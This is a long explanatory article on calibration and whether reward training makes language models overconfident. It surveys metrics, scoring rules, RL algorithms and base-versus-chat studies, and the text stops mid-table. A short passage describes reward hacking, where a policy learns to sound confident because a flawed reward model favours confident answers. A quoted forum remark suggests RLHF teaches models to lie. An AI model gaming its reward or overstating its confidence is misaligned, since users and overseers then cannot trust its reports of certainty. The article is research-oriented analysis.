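# Reward optimisation and overconfidence in language models

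## Calibration, reward and the claim in question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token well across a very large body of text, producing a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

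Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Base models are often well calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's 2023 calibration results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities tracked its accuracy closely, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. Findings like this have led to a general claim that training for reward makes a model overconfident. If maximising reward is enough by itself to cause overconfidence, every reward-trained model will need correcting afterwards, but if the cause is certain rewards or algorithms, developers can change those instead.

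Developers publish little evidence on whether reward optimisation makes language models overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on open models.

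### Measuring calibration

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and attach a confidence to every answer.

| Confidence | Number of answers | Right answers, model A | Right answers, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 15 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are right, 70% of those it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other confidence level. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) write this condition as P(answer right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1. Model B has the same average confidence, 76%, but only 58% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 18 percentage points. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and it differs from accuracy. A model that always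 gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers mostly use three measures, which can disagree. For example, a model might answer five questions with confidence 0.9 and get four right, then answer five more with confidence 0.6 and get two right.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence and take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, suppose half the answers fall in a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8, and the other half in a bin with average confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.4. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE does not distinguish overconfidence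 from underconfidence.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for the one wrong answer. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for each right answer and 0.36 for each wrong one. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 0.225.

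AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Suppose the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A coin flip would score 0.5.

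Small changes to these ten answers pull the measures apart.

| Case | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten answers | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Same answers, new confidences: 0.9 for every right one, 0.8 for every wrong one | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1.00 |
| Original confidences, but one wrong answer at 0.6 becomes right | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Original answers, all with confidence 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

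In the second row, the model ranks its answers perfectly but gives 80% confidence to answers that are always wrong. AUROC doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the confidences. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a more extreme case, in which a model's confidence never exceeds 0.1% and AUROC can still equal 1. The third row shows how comparing a model before and after training can mislead. The confidences are unchanged, but ECE has dropped by two thirds because the model got one more question right, and AUROC has fallen. In the last row, ECE is perfect even though the confidences carry no information about which answers are right.

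ECE also depends on the binning. If one wide bin held all ten answers in the second row, average confidence would be 0.86 and accuracy 0.6, so ECE would be 0.26 instead of 0.38. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

The accuracy effect appears in real experiments. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model further reinforcement learning and measured it on seven tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.135, while accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.6% and AUROC barely changed (0.806 to 0.809). If the model's confidence had stayed the same and been too high throughout, the 2.4-point rise in accuracy would have lowered ECE by about 0.024. Higher accuracy could therefore explain most of the apparent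 improvement in calibration, and Xie and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

### Why prediction training favours calibration

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that optimising it is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a probability distribution to data. Pretraining optimises the logarithmic score, because its loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave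 to the next token.

Suppose a certain phrase continues with word A in 70% of the training text and with word B in the other 30%. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. There the loss is 0.611 (with natural logarithms); at q = 0.95 it is 0.935. The occasional B, to which the overconfident model gave only 5%, costs more than the extra certainty about A saves. In general, average cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

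Other plausible scores lack this property. If the forecaster's score is simply the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, q for A and 1 − q for B, then their average score when A has a probability of 0.7 is 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe this linear score as intuitively appealing but not proper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of whatever they think most likely.

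A model can be calibrated without reaching the minimum of cross-entropy, which no real model does. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower a strictly proper loss. If a model is right on only 60% of the cases where it gives 70%, it can lower its loss simply by changing every 70% to 60%. A flexible network that has trained long enough should already have made this change, even if its predictions are still far from the best possible. This expectation is a heuristic about training and depends on certain conditions.

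A model with limited capacity can reach its lowest possible cross-entropy and still be badly calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues describe points on a line, with class 0 spread evenly from −3 to 1 and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true probability of class 1 is zero below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and one above 1. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly calibrated. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

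The training data must also represent the cases to which the model will later assign probabilities, and the model must not overfit that data. Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident even though they were trained with cross-entropy loss. Once a network classified nearly all its training images correctly, it could lower the loss further only by becoming more certain. On one standard image set, test error fell from 29% to 27% while cross-entropy on the test images got worse. A model can therefore become overconfident without being trained on a reward. According to Błasiok and colleagues, large language models mostly avoid becoming overconfident in this way because they train on so much text that their loss is nearly the same on new data as on the training data.

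Pretraining fits a model to text, so if seven in ten documents repeat a popular error, a model that fits them perfectly gives the error a probability of 70%. Even with flawless data, calibration does not guarantee accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn.

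Good probabilities for the next token do not determine how much probability an answer has, because the same answer can start with different tokens, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that calibration carries over to answers when a base model can predict the distribution of its answers before producing the first token. In their tests, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. The same models became underconfident on school mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step first, because they could not predict which answer the reasoning would reach.

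### Reward training in outline

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a probability distribution over whole responses to a prompt. In each round of training, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and a scorer gives each one a reward. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the sampled responses. It raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage. If two of four sampled answers are right and earn 1 while the wrong ones earn 0, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If three of the four are right in the next round, the right ones have an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75. These adjustments stop only when all the samples earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero.

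In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between responses, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by checking the response, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution. GRPO, a widely used algorithm for such training, compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the other main tool of post-training, applies the cross-entropy loss to example responses and uses no reward.

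Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developers want, and optimising a proxy too hard can make the result worse. Developers therefore often add a KL penalty. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. For any given reward and β, an exact formula describes the best policy.

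### The claim, strong and weak

The strong form of the claim is that maximising any proxy reward makes a model overconfident. Xie and colleagues come close to this when they conclude that "reward optimization induces overconfidence", while maximum likelihood naturally produces calibration. The idea comes from the fact that a policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities, like the improper score above, so without a penalty nothing in it favours stopping at a probability of 70%.

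The weak form of the claim is that reward training makes models overconfident under common conditions, such as when the reward for a right answer doesn't depend on confidence. One reason to expect this, given by Kalai and colleagues, is that guessing is never worse than abstaining, and usually better, when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training with right-or-wrong rewards often degrades calibration, and that adding a Brier term to the reward improves it.

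That second result counts against the strong form. So does an experiment in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), which trained models to predict uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, including those of biological experiments. GRPO produced overconfident probabilities, while PPO and RLOO, which also maximise reward, produced well-calibrated ones. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory predicts calibration only for models trained with losses like cross-entropy, but they note that it "does not preclude" calibration in other models. A defender of the strong form could exclude rewards that contain a term for confidence, but would then be arguing about which conditions matter, which is the weak form.

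Much of the dispute involves the phrase "reward exploitation", which has two meanings. Xie and colleagues use it to mean concentration, where the policy moves its probability towards whatever scores best, even when the score is faultless. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60% on each of many questions and is right on 60% of them. If training raises that probability to 99% without changing the favourites, the model is overconfident by 39 points. If training also replaces wrong favourites so that 99% of them are right, the distribution is just as concentrated, but the model is calibrated.

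The other meaning, usually called "reward hacking", is gaining reward from errors in the score. For example, a reward model may score confident answers higher than their accuracy deserves, and the policy then learns to sound confident. Better scoring can remove that kind of exploitation, but it doesn't prevent concentration, because a policy scored by a perfect checker can gain just as much by putting all its probability on one answer.

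## Which of a model's outputs counts as its probability

The GPT-4 calibration results come from a chart in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI tested the model on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. For each question, OpenAI read the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, sorted them into bins, and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training.

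This chart shows how likely the model is to produce a letter. Researchers can also get a confidence from a language model in other ways, and these can give different numbers for the same answer.

### Four readings of confidence

Answer probability is the policy's probability of producing a given answer. It is easiest to measure when each option has a letter, because the answer is then a single token. With open questions, the probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues expected calibrated answer probabilities only when the model could see the options first (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). In that format, their largest base models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions.

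The same paper introduced the self-evaluation probability, called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability the model assigns to "true". For stated confidence, the researcher asks the model to write its confidence as a number or phrase. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), for example, shows the model its full response and asks for a score from 0 to 100. Sample agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that agreement does not guarantee correctness, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

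Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia and gets these results:

| Reading | What the researcher does | Confidence in Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Reads the probability of the one-word response "Canberra" | 55% |
| Self-evaluation probability | Asks whether "Canberra" is correct and reads the probability of "yes" | 70% |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | 95% |
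| Sample agreement | Draws ten responses, nine of which name Canberra | 90% |

Some of the disagreement comes from wording and chance. Suppose the model also has a 25% probability of naming Canberra in a longer sentence. Its answer probability over all wordings is 80%, and the ten samples happened to include nine such responses instead of the expected eight. With enough samples, and with wordings grouped by meaning, sample agreement approximates answer probability. The other two readings come from different prompts and need not match it. Determining which reading is calibrated requires more than one question.

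Even the probability of a given answer varies with the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models on each of four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt used to measure its probability. To avoid penalising long answers, they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 have a joint probability of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.6.

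This score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which also asked for a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the other prompt. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, and average AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A researcher who tests a base model with one prompt and a chat model with another could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training.

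### Does the probability of saying something measure belief?

When OpenAI released the GPT-4 report, some readers in an online forum took the chart as a bad sign for RLHF. One guessed that the training was unwittingly teaching the model to lie. Paul Christiano, a co-author of a 2017 paper on reinforcement learning from human preferences, disagreed. He argued that if a model estimates an 80% chance that A is the right answer and a 20% chance that B is, users would probably want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than say B one time in five.

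This preference leads to more correct answers. If the estimate is accurate, always saying A is right 80% of the time, while saying A and B in proportion to their chances is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. But a model that always says A has an answer probability of 100%, so a calibration chart shows it as overconfident by 20 points, even if its estimate is still 80%. In a pretrained model, the answer probability and the estimate are roughly equal because the model's task is to predict what text comes next. After RLHF, the probability of saying A reflects how good a response A is rather than how likely A is to be right.

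GPT-4's ECE is about the size this argument implies. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU questions correctly. If it had always given its chosen letter a probability of 1 and the other three letters 0, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 0.136 for the chosen letters and about 0.045 for the others, since one of the other three would have been right 13.6% of the time. The chosen letters are a quarter of all the options, so the weighted average is 0.068, close to the 0.074 on the chart.

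The match is only suggestive, since the chart covers a subset of MMLU. The model also had not moved all its probability to one letter. Another participant pointed out that the model was much better calibrated for probabilities between 10% and 40% than for those between 60% and 90%, and that Christiano's explanation did not account for the difference. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that a simple temperature adjustment made RLHF models fairly well calibrated on several tests, which would be impossible if every answer probability were 0 or 1.

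Another objection accepted Christiano's account of the chart but held that a useful property had been lost. Pretraining pushes the answer probabilities themselves towards calibration, and this is valuable even if asking the model for a probability might also recover a calibrated one. Keeping the answer probabilities calibrated need not make the answers worse, at least for short ones, because a developer can leave the probabilities at 80% and 20% and have the software always pick the most probable answer.

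The discussion also raised a problem with asking a model to state its probability. Even then, RLHF probably doesn't act as a proper scoring rule, because the learned reward doesn't make good quantitative trade-offs. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a type of question. Under the Brier score, the average penalty is 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.1825 for stating 95%. A reward model would have to reproduce this small difference to teach the model to say 80%. Human raters see one response at a time, and "95%" looks better than "80%" whenever the answer is right. The advantage of saying 80% appears only on average over many questions.

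Christiano's argument explains why answer probabilities might become too high without any change in what the model could report about its uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model will report its uncertainty well. The argument also covers self-evaluation, because "true" is an answer too. A model that estimates an 80% chance that a proposed answer is right does best to reply "true" every time. Only stated confidence lets a model give the same response every time and still express 80%, so it is the better test of whether the model still has a usable estimate after training.

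### Stated confidence in chat models

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues ran an early version of this test on five chat models trained with RLHF. Most of the companies did not offer token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the share of the most common answer to estimate its probability. They compared this sample agreement with the probability the model stated when asked for its best guess. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The table gives ECE for sample agreement first and for stated confidence second.

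| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often improved calibration much more. On SciQ, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.201 to 0.056 for GPT-4 and from 0.234 to 0.065 for GPT-3.5. But better calibration did not always mean a better ranking of answers. Tian and colleagues also measured a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. By this measure, stated confidence did worse than sample agreement on TriviaQA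 for Claude 1 (0.839 against 0.915) and Llama 2 (0.793 against 0.865).

These results support Christiano's distinction, since for most of the models, stated confidence was closer to accuracy than the tendency to repeat an answer was. The evidence is weaker for the two Claude models, because Tian and colleagues sampled them with a default setting that draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. Any token with a probability above 70% then appears every time, which makes agreement higher than the answer probability. The paper also shows that Llama 2's answer probabilities were generally worse calibrated after RLHF, but it measured stated confidence only in finished chat models, so it can't show whether training improved or damaged the calibration of stated confidence.

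Later results are less favourable to stated confidence. Kim and Kang used Tian and colleagues' prompt to elicit stated confidence, but across their five models its ECE averaged 0.433, compared with 0.308 for answer probability in the same prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, which of the two was better calibrated depended on the prompt used to measure answer probability. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

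Larger models vary widely in how overconfident they are. Scale AI asked several of OpenAI's reasoning models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The o1 model stated 93% on average and was right on 8% of the questions, while the later o3 stated 55% and was right on 20%. Both were badly overconfident, but the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 85 percentage points in o1 to 35 in o3. Training can evidently change stated confidence a lot, in this case for the better.

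### The same models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They tested the instruction-tuned versions twice. One test used the same plain prompt as the base model. The other used the chat template, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. This made it possible to separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format. Their ECE values for answer probability were:

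| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

More than four fifths of the average increase was present with the plain prompt, so the chat format explains only a small part of it. The average Brier score also got worse, from 0.153 to 0.232, even though average accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. The effect varied widely between models. Between the base model and the chat version, ECE rose by 0.05 for the larger Llama model and by 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, although both had what their developers call instruction tuning.

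The researchers then asked explicitly for confidence in each question's four options, as a self-evaluation probability, as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". With the chat template, they ran one test with the option in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given that answer, and another with the option supplied by the user. The next table shows average ECE.

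| Reading | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Chat, answer shown as the model's own | Chat, answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation probability | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The 2023 forum discussion included a forecast that models would be much worse at stating a probability than pretrained models were at assigning one, and that RLHF models would do about as well as pretrained models when asked to state one. The first part holds up, because the base models had an average ECE of 0.06 for answer probability and 0.39 for stated percentages. The second part does not hold for these six models. The calibration of stated percentages got worse after post-training in every pair, with or without the chat template. If post-training had changed only how often the models give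 their most likely answer, the calibration of their stated confidence should not have worsened.

These figures are not comparable with those of Tian and colleagues, whose models rated only their own best guess. When a model rates all four options, three-quarters of its ratings are for wrong answers. A model that gave 85% to every option would have an ECE of 0.60, about as high as the chat models' average for percentages. The four confidences for a question should add up to 100%, but when the answers appeared as the model's own, the average total was between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on the reading. Much of the measured overconfidence therefore comes from failing to reject wrong options, including options that the model might never have chosen.

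Confidence was higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user, by 16 points for self-evaluation, 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The six open models, on average, also showed it on school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having produced an answer as evidence that the answer is good.

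A milder form of this bias exists without any chat template. Kadavath and colleagues noticed that their models tended to find their own samples more plausible, even though the prompt didn't identify them as the model's own. Kim and Kang found that stated confidence was biased towards a model's own wrong answers when the prompt did not say who had written them. A model's samples are, after all, the answers to which it already gives a high probability. The chat format also labels whose answer it is. Changing only this label reduced average ECE for stated phrases from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34, so some of the overconfidence in chat models depends on how the researcher asks. The effect is uneven, though, and moving the answer to the user's turn barely changed the self-evaluation error of the smaller Qwen model.

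None of these before-and-after comparisons shows that reward training caused the change. The instruction-tuned models had been through SFT as well as training on preferences or rewards, and the GPT-4 chart also compares a pretrained model with one that had completed all of its post-training. SFT alone could cause some of the miscalibration, because it uses far fewer examples than pretraining and a model can overfit them, as the image classifiers of 2017 did. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of poor calibration. The large differences between model families could come from either stage.

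Separating the effects of the training stages requires several versions of one model, each trained from the same starting point with a different method. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) makes such a comparison on MMLU between the base Llama 3.1 8B and versions trained with SFT, with GRPO and with DPO, a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. More direct evidence comes from experiments that start from a fixed model, apply only reward training, and measure confidence in the same way before and after.

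## The argument that maximising reward produces overconfidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gave an early version of the theoretical case against reward training. If one response earns more than any other, the policy with the highest average reward always gives that response, even when the reward captures exactly what people want. The policy then has no spread of probabilities from which to measure its uncertainty.

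To get from there to overconfidence, the argument needs five premises:

1. A policy's average reward is linear in its probabilities, so at least one of the best policies puts all its probability on a single response.
2. The reward contains no term for confidence.
3. On new questions, nothing the model has learned separates the cases where its best guess is right from those where it is wrong.
4. Training brings the policy close to the highest possible reward.
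5. Researchers read the model's confidence from its answer probability.

It follows that the policy gives its best guess a probability near 1, while its accuracy stays below that.

Suppose a model is asked many questions that look alike to it, and on each one answer A has a 60% chance of being right, B 30% and C 10%. A calibrated base model assigns the three answers those probabilities. Its sampled answers are right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. Its average confidence in them is also 46%, because it answers A with confidence 0.6 60% of the time, B with confidence 0.3 30% of the time, and C with confidence 0.1 10% of the time.

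Under a correctness-only reward, a policy that gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c receives an average reward of 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A always adds 0.003, so the reward is highest at a = 1. That policy is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 100%. Compared with the base model, accuracy has risen by 14 points and confidence by 54. Always picking the base model's most probable answer would have given the same accuracy at a confidence of 60%.

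### Ties between responses

A linear function of the probabilities always reaches its maximum at a corner, where one response has all the probability, but it may also do so elsewhere. In Proposition 4.1 of *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim that without an entropy term, "any optimal solution" puts probability 1 on a single correct response. Their proof uses a linear programming theorem that guarantees only that some optimum lies at a corner. In the appendix, they find that every distribution over correct responses earns the same reward, and then narrow the conclusion to optima at corners.

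Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that when right responses earn 1 and wrong ones 0, every policy that gives only right responses is optimal. If a problem has 1,000 correct solutions, a policy that always writes the same one earns 1, and so does a policy that writes each of them 0.1% of the time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the objective as "completely flat" over this set of policies. Maximising reward requires a policy to put all its probability on one response only when that response is the unique best one.

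In this example, the tie doesn't affect calibration. All 1,000 solutions end in the same number, so the total probability of that answer and the accuracy are both 1 under either policy. The policies differ only if confidence means the probability of the whole response, which is one of the measures that Ma and colleagues use. By that measure, the first policy has a confidence of 1 and the second has a confidence of 0.001, although both are always right. Collapsing onto one solution reduces diversity, but it is overconfidence only if that solution is sometimes wrong.

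Ties do affect calibration when several answers are equally likely to be right. Suppose A and B each have a 45% chance of being right and C has 10%. Every mixture of A and B is right 45% of the time, but an even mixture has an average confidence of 50%, while always answering A has a confidence of 100%. More generally, suppose each question has one right answer and k answers tie for the best chance, m. Any optimal policy then has an accuracy of m and an average confidence of at least 1/k. The k chances cannot add up to more than 1, so m is at most 1/k, and the policy's average confidence is at least as high as its accuracy.

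An optimal policy is therefore overconfident on average unless it is always right, or the tied answers cover every possibility and it picks evenly among them, as with a fair coin. The five-premise argument still holds even though Proposition 4.1 fails, but the amount of overconfidence depends on which optimal policy training reaches.

### Objectives that are not linear

A Brier term in the reward, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus makes the objective nonlinear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy no longer necessarily puts all its probability on a single output. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their training runs, so their experiments match the theory in this respect, but many RLHF systems use a nonzero penalty.

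The training algorithm can also change the objective, even when the reward stays the same. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that several algorithms maximise the average of h(t), where t is the policy's probability of answering a question correctly and h is an increasing function. h(t) is equal to t for REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, and close to arcsin √t for GRPO.

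The shape of h matters when questions look alike, because the policy then has to give the same probabilities on all of them. In the three-answer example the objective becomes

0.6 h(a) + 0.3 h(b) + 0.1 h(c).

If h were the logarithm, this would be the logarithmic score, and the calibrated policy would be best. With GRPO's function, always answering A scores 0.94 and the calibrated policy scores 0.74, so concentrating on one answer is still better. But if there are five answers, each with a 20% chance of being right, always giving the same one scores 0.31, while spreading the probability evenly scores 0.46. Whenever one answer is right more than half the time, always giving that answer maximises GRPO's objective. Otherwise, the best policy may spread its probability over several answers.

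### From training questions to new ones

The checker has the right answer to each training question, and the model can learn it. If the model gives that answer every time, a confidence of 1 is calibrated. The model can be overconfident only on questions where its best guess is sometimes wrong.

Suppose training teaches the model to answer a share s of new questions correctly every time and leaves it with 60% accuracy on the rest. If its confidence is 1 on every new question, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.4(1 − s). The gap is 40 percentage points if the model has learned nothing that transfers, 20 if it has mastered half of the new questions, and 4 if it has mastered 90%. The third premise is false for every question the model has learned to answer. It also becomes false if the model learns to recognise the questions where B or C is right, because it can then give those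 answers and its accuracy rises to match its confidence.

The argument also needs a reason why certainty spreads to questions the model can't answer. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's scores for possible responses change continuously with its input. A policy that is certain on a training question is therefore nearly certain in some neighbourhood of that question, even though correctness can change abruptly there. This step is weak because continuity doesn't guarantee that the neighbourhood contains any of the questions people will ask.

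A better reason is that models have limited capacity. A model that can't memorise each training answer has to treat similar questions alike, as in the three-answer example. It then gets the highest reward across the whole group by being certain, and it will be just as certain about a new question of the same kind.

There is also some evidence that concentration spreads to prompts outside the training domain. Researchers usually measure concentration by entropy, which is −Σ p log p over the possible outputs and is lower when the probability is more concentrated. With natural logarithms, the calibrated policy in the three-answer example has an entropy of 0.90, and the policy that always answers A has an entropy of 0. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems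 with GRPO. Entropy fell on prompts from other domains too, though by less than on mathematics. The entropy on a prompt was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on it, so low entropy was not limited to questions the model could answer.

### How small advantages become near-certainty

Xie and colleagues argue that training with PPO or GRPO brings a policy close to the corner where its reward is highest, which the location of the maximum alone does not guarantee. Both methods weight each update by the advantage, so tokens with "even slight advantages" gain probability at every update until they are almost certain to be chosen.

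The smallest case has two answers, with A right on 60% of questions and B on the other 40%. Let the policy give A the probability π = 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is a number that training adjusts. SFT on the right answers changes z in proportion to

0.6 − π,

which is zero at π = 0.6, so the policy stops at the calibrated value. For reward training, the average reward is 0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π. Since dπ/dz = π(1 − π), gradient ascent changes z in proportion to

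0.2 π(1 − π).

A's advantage, 0.2(1 − π), is positive for every π between 0 and 1, so the policy keeps moving towards A until it is certain. The advantage shrinks as A becomes more common, but its size affects only how fast the policy moves.

If Δ is the difference between the two answers' chances and η is the learning rate, then dz/dt = ηΔπ(1 − π). If the odds start even, the solution is 2z + e^z − e^−z = ηΔt. The table gives the training time needed when η = 1.

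| Probability of A | A right 60%, B 40% (Δ = 0.2) | A right 51%, B 49% (Δ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 66 | 660 |
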